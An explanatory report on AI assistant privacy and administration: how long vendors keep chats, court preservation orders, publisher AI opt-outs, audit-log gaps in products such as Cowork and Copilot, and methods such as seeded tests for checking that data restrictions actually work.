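Many assistants offer a private mode meant to keep conversations out of the user's history, but the vendor still stores them for a while. Kochar and colleagues found that Perplexity keeps its incognito threads for 24 hours, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy in language models, reports that OpenAI kept ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days as of autumn 2025.

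An assistant has to store earlier messages to continue a conversation. Google says Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context. Google keeps the chat for another two days, partly in case of a system failure. Google also says it does not train on temporary chats, so here the label is misleading only about storage.

These differences matter to anyone choosing a private mode for a sensitive question, because a court or an intruder could still obtain a chat during the 30 days it is kept, even though the user may no longer be able to see it. A company whose policy tells staff to use "temporary" mode should therefore state how many days each approved product keeps these chats.

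### Feedback can override an opt-out

According to Google, when someone with Keep activity off sends feedback about Gemini, the feedback includes the last 24 hours of their chats, along with uploaded files and data from connected apps. If they ask Gemini to explain a medical letter in the morning and send feedback about a bad recipe that afternoon, Google also receives the letter.

Google may then use all of this to improve its products and AI models. Human reviewers read feedback, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Without the feedback, Google would have kept the chats for 72 hours.

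Other vendors had similar exceptions in 2025. Mireshghallah and Li quote OpenAI's warning that a thumbs up or thumbs down could let the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user had opted out. Anthropic kept conversations linked to feedback for up to 10 years. Mireshghallah and Li call the practice deceptive because a small gesture overrides every other privacy setting.

Vendors need some context to investigate a complaint. Google says that human review is necessary to identify and address reported problems, and that the law sometimes requires it. These are good reasons to read the conversation about the recipe, but much weaker reasons to collect an unrelated conversation from that morning. A notice beside the feedback button could list the chats about to be sent and let the user remove some.

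### Abuse monitoring and deletion

Vendors also keep data to detect misuse. Kochar and colleagues report that Google stores all prompts and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days to look for policy violations. Developers use this API to build Gemini into their own software, so a company that promises its customers deletion within 30 days could break that promise by using it, unless it negotiates different terms.

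A provider may keep a conversation much longer if an automated system flags it. Mireshghallah and Li report that, as of autumn 2025, Anthropic kept flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. They object that the criteria for flagging are opaque, so a user can't predict which conversations will be kept longer.

Vendors have a strong reason to continue abuse monitoring under ordinary opt-outs, because people planning abuse would be especially likely to opt out. But this reason does not establish how long a vendor needs the data or justify using it for anything else. An administrator can reasonably accept the monitoring and still ask how long the vendor keeps flagged conversations and who can read them.

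Deleting a chat also has limits once people have read it or a company has trained a model on it. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it from the account. Turning off the "Keep activity" setting affects only future chats. Mireshghallah and Li add that xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, can't remove data from a model that has already been trained on it.

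### Gemini and phone apps

In June 2025, Google emailed Android users to say that from July 7, Gemini would help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off." Many recipients had turned off this setting, now called Keep activity, for privacy, and the email seemed to mean that Gemini would access their messages anyway.

According to Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025), the email gave no steps for refusing the change and reportedly linked to a page that did little to explain it. Google then told the outlet that the update was good for users because it let them send messages, make calls and set timers with the activity setting off. Google said it would still not review their chats or use them to improve its AI models. Users could also disconnect the apps on a separate page.

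Li reports in *Gemini will soon work as your Android assistant even with 'Activity' disabled* that, before the update, turning off the activity setting also made these four app connections unavailable. Google then made the connections independent of that setting, but any that a user had already switched off individually stayed off. Mireshghallah and Li therefore describe the update too broadly when they say it "automatically enabled" access to these apps' data.

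Google's explanation is convincing for people who had turned the setting off only to avoid training. They gained useful functions and remained opted out of training. But anyone who had used the setting to keep Gemini away from their phone apps lost that protection unless they found the other page, because the setting no longer covered app access. When someone asks Gemini to call or message a contact, it also processes the phone's call and message logs.

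The change went ahead, and in October 2026 Google still listed Phone, Messages and WhatsApp as available whether the Keep activity setting was on or off. It listed Google Workspace as unavailable with the setting off. Google also warned that settings for Google Assistant, its older assistant, do not apply to apps connected to Gemini, so someone who restricted Assistant on the lock screen has to check Gemini separately.

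### The court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A court order can also override a retention setting. After The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, a magistrate judge ordered the company on May 13, 2025, to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and API outputs. The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

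According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or API use under a zero data retention agreement. Under such an agreement, OpenAI never stores the prompts and answers, so it had nothing to preserve.

OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, and appealed. Its deletion policy already made an exception for data that the law required it to keep. Users who believed that "delete" always meant permanent removal within 30 days were therefore mistaken, although few could have expected the exception to apply to almost everyone at once.

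OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the users were.

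On October 22, OpenAI told users that it no longer had to keep new data indefinitely. That was true for nearly everyone, but the announcement omitted the exception for the listed domains. OpenAI said it would store the older data, from April to September 2025, under restricted access and use it only to meet legal obligations. The period begins before the order, presumably because chats deleted in April were still within the 30 days before permanent deletion when the order arrived.

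In a separate dispute, the Times and other plaintiffs asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. On January 5, 2026, a district judge upheld the orders to produce it, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms the company complied, after removing or masking personal information and limiting what the plaintiffs could copy. No chat setting protects against an order like this, though a vendor can't hand over conversations it never stored.

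### Consumer and business terms

On consumer plans, vendors usually train on chats unless the user opts out. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the rules of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links to other policies, and opened accounts to see what new users were shown.

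They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default. Some kept chats indefinitely, some offered no opt-out, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. The rules were scattered across documents, and OpenAI alone had at least six separate policies. Like the 2026 audit, the study examined documents, not the companies' systems. The researchers wrote "appear" because the policies often left out essential details.

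Mireshghallah and Li describe Anthropic's position that spring differently. They say Anthropic had trained on consumer chats only when users explicitly reported material to it. In September 2025, it began training on the chats of everyone who did not opt out and extended retention for those users from 30 days to five years. Existing users had until September 28 to decide. The two studies agree on Anthropic's default after that change.

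Anthropic's change did not affect enterprise customers, whose commercial terms still excluded their data from training. OpenAI also does not train on business data by default. These terms offer stronger protection than a consumer's opt-out setting because customers can enforce them as part of a contract, and vendors usually can't change them by updating a help page.

Business terms, however, cover only data entered through a business account. If someone at Marlow Valves pastes a confidential bid into a personal ChatGPT account, consumer terms apply to the bid, and the administrator's choices in the company's tenant have no effect.

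A contract can also restrict training without limiting retention. During the preservation order, OpenAI did not train on its API customers' data by default, but it had to keep that data unless the customer had a zero data retention agreement. A company that had negotiated only restrictions on training would have had no protection against the longer storage.

Business accounts also move control from the employee to the employer. On a work or school account, the administrator controls Gemini's activity settings, and Google warns that users may be unable to see how long it keeps their chats. The same product may therefore keep a longer record at work than it does when an employee uses a private mode at home.

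### Website owners and AI search

Website owners face the same problem with content they publish. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what they may take. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* describes Google-Extended, a name that publishers can list in this file, as a way to manage how their content is used to train Gemini models. A publisher who blocked Google-Extended could easily conclude that Google's AI products would no longer learn from the site.

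In May 2025, however, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, testified in the company's search antitrust case that the opt-out covered DeepMind's work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025). Google's search organization could take a Gemini model and train it further for its own products, such as the AI Overviews that appear above search results. Asked whether that training could include content from publishers who had opted out, Collins answered, "Correct — for use in search."

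Futurism's *Permission Planted* describes a 2024 document from the trial showing that Google had collected 160 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, and removed half of them because of opt-outs. Futurism concludes that Google was still training on the removed 80 billion tokens for search. But the testimony it quotes shows only that the search organization was able to do so, not how much of the text it used.

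Google left the gap deliberately. Bloomberg Law's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search* (2025) reports that, according to an internal document, Google considered asking publishers for permission or letting them opt out directly. The company decided that this would make training its search models too complicated and drew what the document called a "hard red line." Publishers could control search previews, and those controls also applied to AI Overviews, but using them changed how a site looked in ordinary results.

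Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since imposed a wider opt-out. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on June 3, requires Google to let publishers withhold their search content from its generative AI, both inside and outside search. The controls must cover training, fine-tuning and grounding, in which an AI system retrieves pages while answering and bases its answer on them. Google may not penalize a site in ordinary search results for opting out.

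The CMA's first draft did not cover fine-tuning for search. The final version does, after many respondents asked for it and some argued that Google could otherwise fine-tune its models on pages that publishers had withheld from grounding. The CMA was not persuaded that publishers needed more detailed controls, such as separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, so publishers still have no right to choose only one of them.

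The CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, so the rule protects more than newspapers. It would also cover Marlow's public product catalog.

Google had already begun work on a new control, and *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would offer the controls worldwide. By July it was testing them in Search Console, its tool for website owners, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026). PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google needs the nine-month implementation period to offer choices for individual pages. That period would end in early March 2027 if it runs from the date of the decision.

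A site owner who objects to both uses therefore needs Google-Extended to opt out of Gemini training and the Search Console control, where it is available, to opt out of AI features in search.

The European Union has not gone as far as Britain. Reuters reported on September 1, in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), that regulators were questioning publishers about the new control. Replies to the European Commission's questionnaire were due on August 28. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the replies may determine whether the control is enough.

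## When do audit logs miss AI activity?

Audit logs miss AI activity when a vendor releases a new product or feature without connecting it to the logs, as Anthropic did with Cowork in January 2026. Logging can also fail in a product or feature it is supposed to cover, and a record may omit details an investigator needs.

### What a useful record contains

To notice that a restriction isn't working, an organization has to know who acted, on which surface, what the AI system read, which tool it called and which policy applied. Microsoft documents a field for each of these in Copilot's audit records:

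| Question | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The user, and the agent if there was one |
| On which surface? | The host application, such as Word or Outlook |
| What did Copilot read? | Each file or email, its sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or changed it |
| Which tool did it call? | The plugin, such as Bing web search |
| Which policy applied? | The policy that blocked or restricted access to an item |

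The policy field records successful blocks. If a DLP rule fails to run, the field will probably be empty, as it is when no rule applies. An investigator can instead search for items labeled "Confidential" that Copilot read successfully and that have no policy listed. The results still need checking because some will be innocent, such as emails too old for the rule to cover.

Microsoft includes these records in its standard auditing for its own Copilot products. For AI applications from other companies, the customer has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing, and Microsoft then keeps the records for 180 days. If a company hasn't turned on this billing, the log may not show an employee's use of a rival chatbot.

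### Audit logs, compliance interfaces and telemetry

Vendors offer several kinds of records, and an administrator who has one kind may assume it contains what another does. Anthropic warns customers that its Compliance API, which lets a customer's own software retrieve records, is easy to confuse with its audit logs and data exports. Anthropic also sends telemetry, a stream of data about how a product is running, in a common format called OpenTelemetry.

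| Record | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Who did what and when, without prompts or answers | Tracing sign-ins and changes to settings |
| Compliance API | Audit events, plus chats, files and session transcripts | Investigations and legal requests |
| Data export | A bulk copy of the organization's data | Taking everything at once |
| Telemetry | Tool calls, errors, costs and approvals, usually without content | Live monitoring and alerts |

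Anthropic's audit log identifies a chat only by a code, without its title or text. The coding-tool company Cursor also leaves content out of its audit log. According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, the log records changes to settings and membership but never prompts, agent output or generated code. Cursor lists these omissions clearly under the heading "What is not logged."

Even changes to settings have not always left a record. Microsoft announced in a notice to administrators that it would begin logging changes to Copilot agent settings in November 2025. A company may therefore find no record of who changed its agent settings that summer.

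### Cowork's 200 days outside the Compliance API

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working on a user's folders, reached business customers long before the Compliance API covered it. The dates of both events come mainly from Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps, its *Claude Platform release notes* and its launch post, *Cowork* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 12 | Cowork opens as a research preview for some individual subscribers |
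| January 23 | Team and Enterprise customers get the preview |
| February 24 | Anthropic adds administrator controls and telemetry |
| April 9 | Cowork becomes generally available on the desktop |
| July 7 | Cowork starts to reach the web and mobile apps |
| August 3 | The Compliance API covers web and mobile sessions, in beta |
| August 11 | It covers Cowork and Claude Code on users' machines, in beta |
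| August 26 | Coverage of Cowork and Claude Code leaves beta |

Enterprise customers had desktop Cowork for 200 days before they could retrieve its sessions through the Compliance API. The first 76 days were during the preview, and the other 124 were after general availability. Customers also had no telemetry for the first 32 days, based on CMOtech Asia's report that it was part of the February update. For web and mobile sessions, the delay in Compliance API access was at most 27 days.

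In late March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity. It told organizations that needed audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads." Telemetry could show usage, costs and tool activity, but Anthropic said it did not replace audit logging for compliance.

The page that advised against enabling Cowork also described it as on by default, so administrators who followed the advice had to turn it off. The setting applied to the whole organization, so a hospital with one regulated department had to turn Cowork off for everyone, ask Anthropic for an exception or accept unlogged use. From April 9, Enterprise customers could limit Cowork to particular groups.

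Anthropic's April announcement, *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, did not repeat the warning. It mentioned the Compliance API only to say that customers could match telemetry with Compliance API records through a shared user identifier. A reader could easily have concluded that those records included Cowork sessions. In August, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* acknowledged that the new coverage "closes a gap."

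Anthropic labeled Cowork a preview, published its limits and offered telemetry within about a month. But for four months after general availability, Cowork was on by default and still left no transcript that compliance teams could retrieve.

### Why telemetry was a partial substitute

Telemetry could answer some of an investigator's questions about Cowork, but only for customers who had set it up. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters the address of a collector, a server that receives the events. For desktop sessions, the exporter runs on the employee's device by default and uses that device's network connection. If the device can't reach the collector, the missing events could look like inactivity.

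Current versions also leave out most content unless the administrator changes a policy on each device. By default, the events identify the folders a user has connected but not the files Claude opens in them. If an employee at Marlow Valves connected a Projects folder that contained bids, the administrator could see that Claude had used its tools during the session, but not whether it had opened a bid.

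### What the Compliance API covers now

By November 2026, the Compliance API returned sessions from Cowork, from Claude Code on users' machines, and from several newer products, including Anthropic's browser extension and its add-ins for Microsoft and Google office applications. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists what it still omits:

- Claude Code sessions that use a developer-console key or run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms;
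- Claude Code sessions on cloud servers instead of the user's machine;
- sessions on users' machines that are subject to zero data retention;
- sessions on users' machines from products other than Cowork and Claude Code, if the organization has enabled Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Sessions that use console keys also don't receive the settings from the company's main account, so the company would have trouble seeing that its restrictions had no effect in those sessions.

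Anthropic released Cowork to Team and Enterprise customers on the same day, but it offers session transcripts only on the Enterprise plan. It still turns Cowork on by default for both plans, except in organizations that have enabled HIPAA. On its current help page, Anthropic confirms that the Compliance API captures Cowork activity but no longer mentions whether the ordinary audit log and data exports capture it, so customers who rely on either should test whether it does.

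The new coverage doesn't include sessions that ended before capture began. Anthropic captures sessions on users' machines only while the customer has the Compliance API turned on. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* confirms that the feed of audit events isn't retroactive either. If a company learns in December that Cowork may have opened the wrong folder in March, before capture began, it can look for the conversation history on the employee's laptop and check any telemetry it collected. Administrators can't centrally manage or delete that local history, and Anthropic's standard retention policies don't cover it.

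Anthropic keeps transcripts from users' machines for six years by default, but for no more than 30 days in organizations that have enabled HIPAA. Health organizations, which may have the greatest need for an audit trail, therefore have to copy the records out every month to keep them. Cloud sessions have no default retention period, but after a session is deleted, its transcript can't be recovered through the Compliance API.

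### What a transcript leaves out

Anthropic assembles each transcript of a session on a user's machine from the requests that reach its servers. The transcript therefore contains the user's prompts, Claude's answers, and the tool calls and results that passed between them, but "not what occurred on the device." If Claude Code starts a program that processes every file in a folder, the transcript includes the command and any text the program sent back, but it may not name any of the files.

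Searches can miss activity that is in the record. By default, the Compliance API cuts each tool input and each text result at 10,000 bytes (a few pages of text), so a file name near the end of a long result won't appear unless the customer requests more. Cowork and Claude Code call each outside connector by its own tool name, but Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, calls connectors from inside code it writes. A search for a connector's tool name will therefore find its use in Cowork sessions but miss it in Claude Science.

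A company can also lose records when copying them from the Compliance API, because new activity takes a few minutes to appear there. Anthropic warns that a program that retrieves everything since the exact time of its last run can "silently and permanently" drop a session whose final activity was still being processed. To avoid this, the program can search from a few minutes before its last run and discard duplicates.

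### Whether customers learn that records are missing

Cowork's customers could read about the gap, but Microsoft did not tell customers about a 2025 fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot that left some access to files out of the audit log. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Zack Korman, chief technology officer at Pistachio, found the fault by chance and reported it. Microsoft fixed the fault that August but told Korman it had no plans to disclose it, so he disclosed it himself.

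Microsoft also declined to give the fault a public vulnerability number, saying that it wasn't critical and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft made the repair on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install, but the repair didn't restore the missing records. A company that had closed an investigation in July because its log showed nothing suspicious had a reason to reopen it, and only Microsoft could notify every such customer.

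OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the fault as an incident but notes that no specific harm was known. This is only mildly reassuring, because the missing records would have shown any harm.

### How much a clean log proves

The value of a clean log depends on how likely the log was to record the event in question. Suppose Marlow's administrator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent opened the Pricing folder. She searches the log and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be

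P(opened | no record) = 0.2 × (1 − c) / (0.2 × (1 − c) + 0.8),

where c is the chance that the log would have recorded the access.

| Chance that the log records the access | Her estimate after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 0% | 20% |

Marlow's log doesn't record which files the agent opens, so c is zero and her search gave her no evidence either way. Similarly, the Compliance API didn't capture Cowork sessions in March, and OpenAI's Atlas browser had no way to export activity logs. An administrator who hasn't tested a log's coverage doesn't know which row of the table applies.

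### Comparing known actions with the log

The way to estimate c is to do things on purpose and see which of them the log records. Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog did this with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes the steps:

1. They took Microsoft's published list of the administrative events that Copilot Studio logs.
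2. They created a new agent, changed its sign-in and monitoring settings, shared it and published it.
3. They checked the log after 30 minutes and found only two kinds of event, one of them the agent's creation.
4. They waited a full 24 hours, in case the other records were late, and searched again.
5. They compared the actions with the published list. Four documented types of event had left no record.

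Datadog reported the problem on September 2, 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and fixed the logging by October 5. Datadog retested that month and confirmed that all four events now appeared. Microsoft resolved a fifth discrepancy by revising the documentation, saying the event was already being logged as intended.

In November, two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft developed another fix, after which one event sometimes appeared. In March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog was still seeing it. The fault may depend on a condition that differed between the two companies' tests.

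A company that had tested once, in October, would have concluded that the log was complete. Repeated tests also help catch intermittent faults. If an event reaches the log only half the time, one test has a 50 percent chance of missing the fault, while five tests have a 3 percent chance. If 20 test actions in a row all produce records, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 14 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 actions in a row, all recorded. These figures assume that failures are independent. A fault confined to one surface would violate that assumption, so each surface needs its own run of tests.

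Marlow's administrator could do a small version in a day. She would create a harmless test file, write down the time of each action, and then look for the matching record:

| Test action | Record in the log | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file in the chat window | User, time and file | Nothing |
| Have the agent open the same file | Start and end of the job | The file and the tool |
| Have the agent search the web | Start and end of the job | The tool |

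The chat window's row serves as a check on her search. If she couldn't find that record either, she might have chosen the wrong dates or lacked permission to see the results. She should also try something that a policy ought to block, because a record of the block would confirm that both the policy and its logging worked. If there is no record, she needs a separate test of the restriction, such as a seeded test, to find out which of them failed.

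## How can an organization test whether a restriction works?

An organization can test a restriction by attempting what it should prevent and seeing what happens. Because one restriction may have to work in dozens of places, much of the effort goes into deciding where to test. The work has five steps:

1. List the restrictions the organization relies on.
2. Map each one against the surfaces, users and data locations where it has to work.
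3. Read the vendor's documentation and note which of those combinations it covers.
4. Test what the product does in them.
5. Repeat the tests on a schedule and after changes.

### Building a coverage map

An organization should base its list of settings to test on what it wants to prevent, because a vendor's list of important settings may serve another purpose. For example, Microsoft chose its ten recommended priority settings for Copilot to improve "adoption, satisfaction, and retention," and one of them pins Copilot to the Windows taskbar.

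The second step is to make a coverage map for each restriction, with one cell for each combination of surface, user group and data location. Operating systems and software versions can also matter. For example, Cowork, a feature of the Microsoft Copilot app, can take actions for the user. Microsoft lists the policy that blocks those actions for Windows only, starting with version 152 of the app, while a policy on web browsing covers both Windows and macOS. A company with Macs or older versions of the app therefore needs separate cells for them. If the administrator leaves the Cowork policy unset, each user decides whether to allow the actions.

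Google's switch for the Gemini app shows why organizations need to test a restriction separately in each place the AI appears. The switch controls the Gemini website and mobile apps, but Google warned administrators in 2025 that it had no effect on other AI features in Workspace, such as those in Gmail. According to 2025 training slides from the Google reseller Promevo, administrators could turn off the Gemini app for a department or for any group of users, but could turn off Gemini in Gmail only for a department. A project team drawn from several departments could therefore lose access to the app but still have Gemini in Gmail.

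Here is part of a map that the administrator at Marlow Valves, the fictional manufacturer, might draw up for the Pricing folder:

| Surface | User | Location of the bid | Vendor's documentation | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Employee | Pricing folder | Covered | Blocked |
| Agent | Employee | Pricing folder | Not covered | Revealed |
| Mobile app | Employee | Pricing folder | No mention | Not yet tested |
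| Chat window | Contractor | Pricing folder | No mention | Not yet tested |
| Chat window | Employee | Copy attached to an email | No mention | Revealed |

Each row is a case she believes the restriction blocks (B). The last two columns record the behavior the vendor documents (D) and what the software actually does (E). The final row matters because people copy confidential files, and a folder exclusion doesn't cover copies saved elsewhere.

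Each entry from the documentation needs a date. In April 2026, Microsoft stated that its DLP rule for Copilot supported only files stored in SharePoint Online and OneDrive. But Microsoft had also announced that, starting in mid-April, the rule would cover labeled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all locations, and it revised that schedule in June. An administrator who read both pages that summer would have had to test her own tenant to find out whether the change had reached it.

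### Checking a setting's value

Software can check whether a setting has the right value. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes lists of recommended settings, called baselines, for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Its free tool, *ScubaGear*, retrieves an organization's Microsoft 365 settings, compares them with the baseline and reports the differences. *ScubaGoggles* does the same for Google Workspace, though CISA warns that the tool is at an early stage and its output could be wrong.

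CISA's directive *BOD 25-01* requires civilian federal agencies to follow the finalized baselines, but a baseline drops out of the requirement if CISA doesn't update it for a year. The baselines now extend to AI. NIST's *Google Workspace Gemini 1.0.1 Checklist Revisions* (2026) lists a CISA baseline for Gemini dated July 27.

Checking a setting's stored value takes little effort and catches real mistakes. Federal News Network's *CISA releases new tools to help agencies secure Gmail, other Google applications* describes another CISA tool, which notifies an administrator when anyone changes a baseline setting in Google Workspace. That would expose an intruder who loosened a restriction, but not a vendor that changed what the setting does. During the Copilot email fault, CW1226324, the stored rule was intact, so a check of its value would have found nothing wrong.

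A passing result from ScubaGear can also be misleading if the organization hasn't supplied its own configuration file. The tool then uses a default file, which CISA warns may not reflect the organization's actual policies.

A study of voice assistants shows that an on-screen confirmation can be weak evidence that a setting works. In *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026) had three young adults carry out four privacy tasks on Google Home, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri. One task was to verify that a privacy change had taken effect, and the researchers counted it as done when the interface confirmed that the device had registered the change and would apply it.

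By that measure, Alexa did best. Participants needed an average of 29 seconds to verify a change, compared with 50 on Google Home and 60 on Siri, and they rated the task easiest on Alexa. Yet turning off Alexa's voice history could take up to 36 hours to work, so Alexa could keep saving recordings for more than a day after a participant had "verified" the change.

The definition suited the researchers because they were studying how usable the settings were. They stated that they did not try to verify the safeguards inside the products. An administrator who sees "Saved" in a console and ticks a box has done the same check for a different purpose, and she can't tell from it whether the restriction works.

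Microsoft says its simulation mode for data loss prevention (DLP) shows which items a rule matches without enforcing the rule. A simulation can reveal that a rule specifies the wrong label, but not whether Copilot will exclude the matching items.

### Seeded tests

To check behavior directly, a tester can plant unique marker text where a restriction should protect it and see whether the AI system reveals it. Tony Redmond ran such a seeded test after the Copilot email fault, as the blog Office 365 for IT Pros describes. He wrote a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny," labeled it Confidential and sent it. His DLP policy was set to block Copilot from processing anything with that label. When he asked Copilot Chat about Project Bunny, it replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of its sensitivity.

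Redmond had sent the message himself, so a copy was presumably in Sent Items, one of the two folders the fault had affected. But the fix had already reached his tenant, so the test could show only that the rule worked again.

An invented project is a good marker because no other document mentions it. Planting an arbitrary fact about the project, such as a budget of 48,317 euros, makes the test more reliable, because a language model can make up plausible details but could hardly guess that figure.

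Suppose Copilot had answered instead that it knew nothing about Project Bunny. The rule might have blocked the email, or Copilot's search might have missed it, perhaps because the message was too new or the question was badly worded. To tell which happened, the tester needs a second message that is identical except that it has no label and uses a different marker. If Copilot reveals the second message, it could presumably have found the labeled one too.

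| Labeled message | Unlabeled twin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Revealed | The restriction worked this time |
| Revealed | Revealed | The restriction failed |
| Withheld | Not revealed | Inconclusive, because the assistant may have found neither |
| Revealed | Not revealed | The restriction failed, and the search is unreliable |

Redmond didn't need a twin because Copilot's reply mentioned the email. A year earlier, the preview version of the policy hid blocked files with no notice. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) describes how he tested that version. He created three documents about cryptocurrency rules in Iceland, a subject he knew was unlikely to appear elsewhere in his tenant, and cited a made-up regulation in each. Copilot found all three. He then applied labels covered by the policy to two of them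 and searched again, and Copilot found only the unlabeled one.

The third document served as the twin, showing that the search still worked. The first search had also shown that Copilot could find the other two documents before Redmond labeled them. He didn't claim this was a full test, but it rules out the most likely explanation for the missing documents other than the labels.

Small details can spoil a seeded test:

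- The marker belongs in the body of the message, because Microsoft allows Copilot to cite a blocked item, and a title in a citation is not a leak.
- The labeled message and its twin need different markers, or the tester can't tell which one an answer came from.
- The tester should sign in as an ordinary employee, since Copilot searches with the permissions of whoever asks.
- Each question needs a new chat and each round needs new markers, in case the assistant repeats something from an earlier conversation.
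- After changing a Copilot DLP policy, the tester should wait out the four hours that an update may take.

The same method can test restrictions outside AI. In a Microsoft training exercise on ordinary email, the student sends a colleague three invented employee numbers and should receive a notice that a data loss prevention (DLP) policy blocked the message. The notice makes the result easier to interpret.

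### Should tests cover more places or repeat the same one?

Suppose an assistant can search four mail folders (Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts and Archive) from five surfaces (a website, a desktop app, a mobile app, an email program and a word processor). A rule should keep it from using emails with either of two labels. The map then has 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 cells.

Suppose the rule fails in Sent Items and Drafts, but only on the website. The fault affects 4 of the 40 cells (2 folders × 1 surface × 2 labels). An administrator who tests only the inbox, with both labels on all five surfaces, runs ten tests and misses the fault. Ten cells chosen at random would have a 70 percent chance of including an affected one, and 20 would have a 95 percent chance.

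She can improve on random choice by thinking about how faults arise. This fault doesn't depend on the label, so if it causes a leak every time, she would be certain to find it with 20 tests, one for each folder on each surface, all using the same label.

Repeating a test in one cell answers a different question, which is how often the restriction fails there. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest leak rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

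p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an administrator tests a restriction ten times and sees no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That upper limit falls to 7 percent after 40 tries without a leak and to 1 percent after 300. It applies only where the administrator tested, so 300 clean tries in the inbox don't show whether the restriction works in Drafts.

The table compares two ways of spending 40 tests. In the first three rows, the fault affects the four cells described above.

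| Fault | Chance that 40 tries in one inbox cell find it | Chance that one try in each cell finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks every time in 4 cells | 0% | 100% |
| Leaks half the time in 4 cells | 0% | 94% |
| Leaks one time in ten in 4 cells | 0% | 34% |
| Leaks one time in ten in all 40 cells | 99% | 99% |

The administrator should test every cell once before repeating any, unless she already suspects a particular one. A fault confined to a few cells can be found only by testing those cells, though where she tests doesn't matter if the fault is the same everywhere.

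Repeating tests matters more when the same question can produce different results, such as when a restriction depends on a language model obeying an instruction, or when a vendor's fix has reached only some servers. For the fault in the third row, running eight full rounds, or 320 tests, would raise the chance of finding it from 34 to 97 percent. A label check in ordinary software usually behaves the same way each time, so one round gives much better evidence.

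The two labels in each folder can share a twin, so a full round takes 60 questions, 40 about labeled messages and 20 about twins. An administrator could ask them by hand in a day or, if the vendor permits automated use, write a program to ask them.

### How often to repeat the tests

A round of tests shows that a restriction worked that day. If an organization tests every T days and each round would catch the fault, a new fault goes undetected for at most T days, and T/2 days on average. The organization may never detect a fault that the vendor fixes between two rounds.

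| Interval | Longest time unseen | Average time unseen | Chance of catching a fault that lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 100% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 100% |
| 91 days | 91 days | 45.5 days | 33% |

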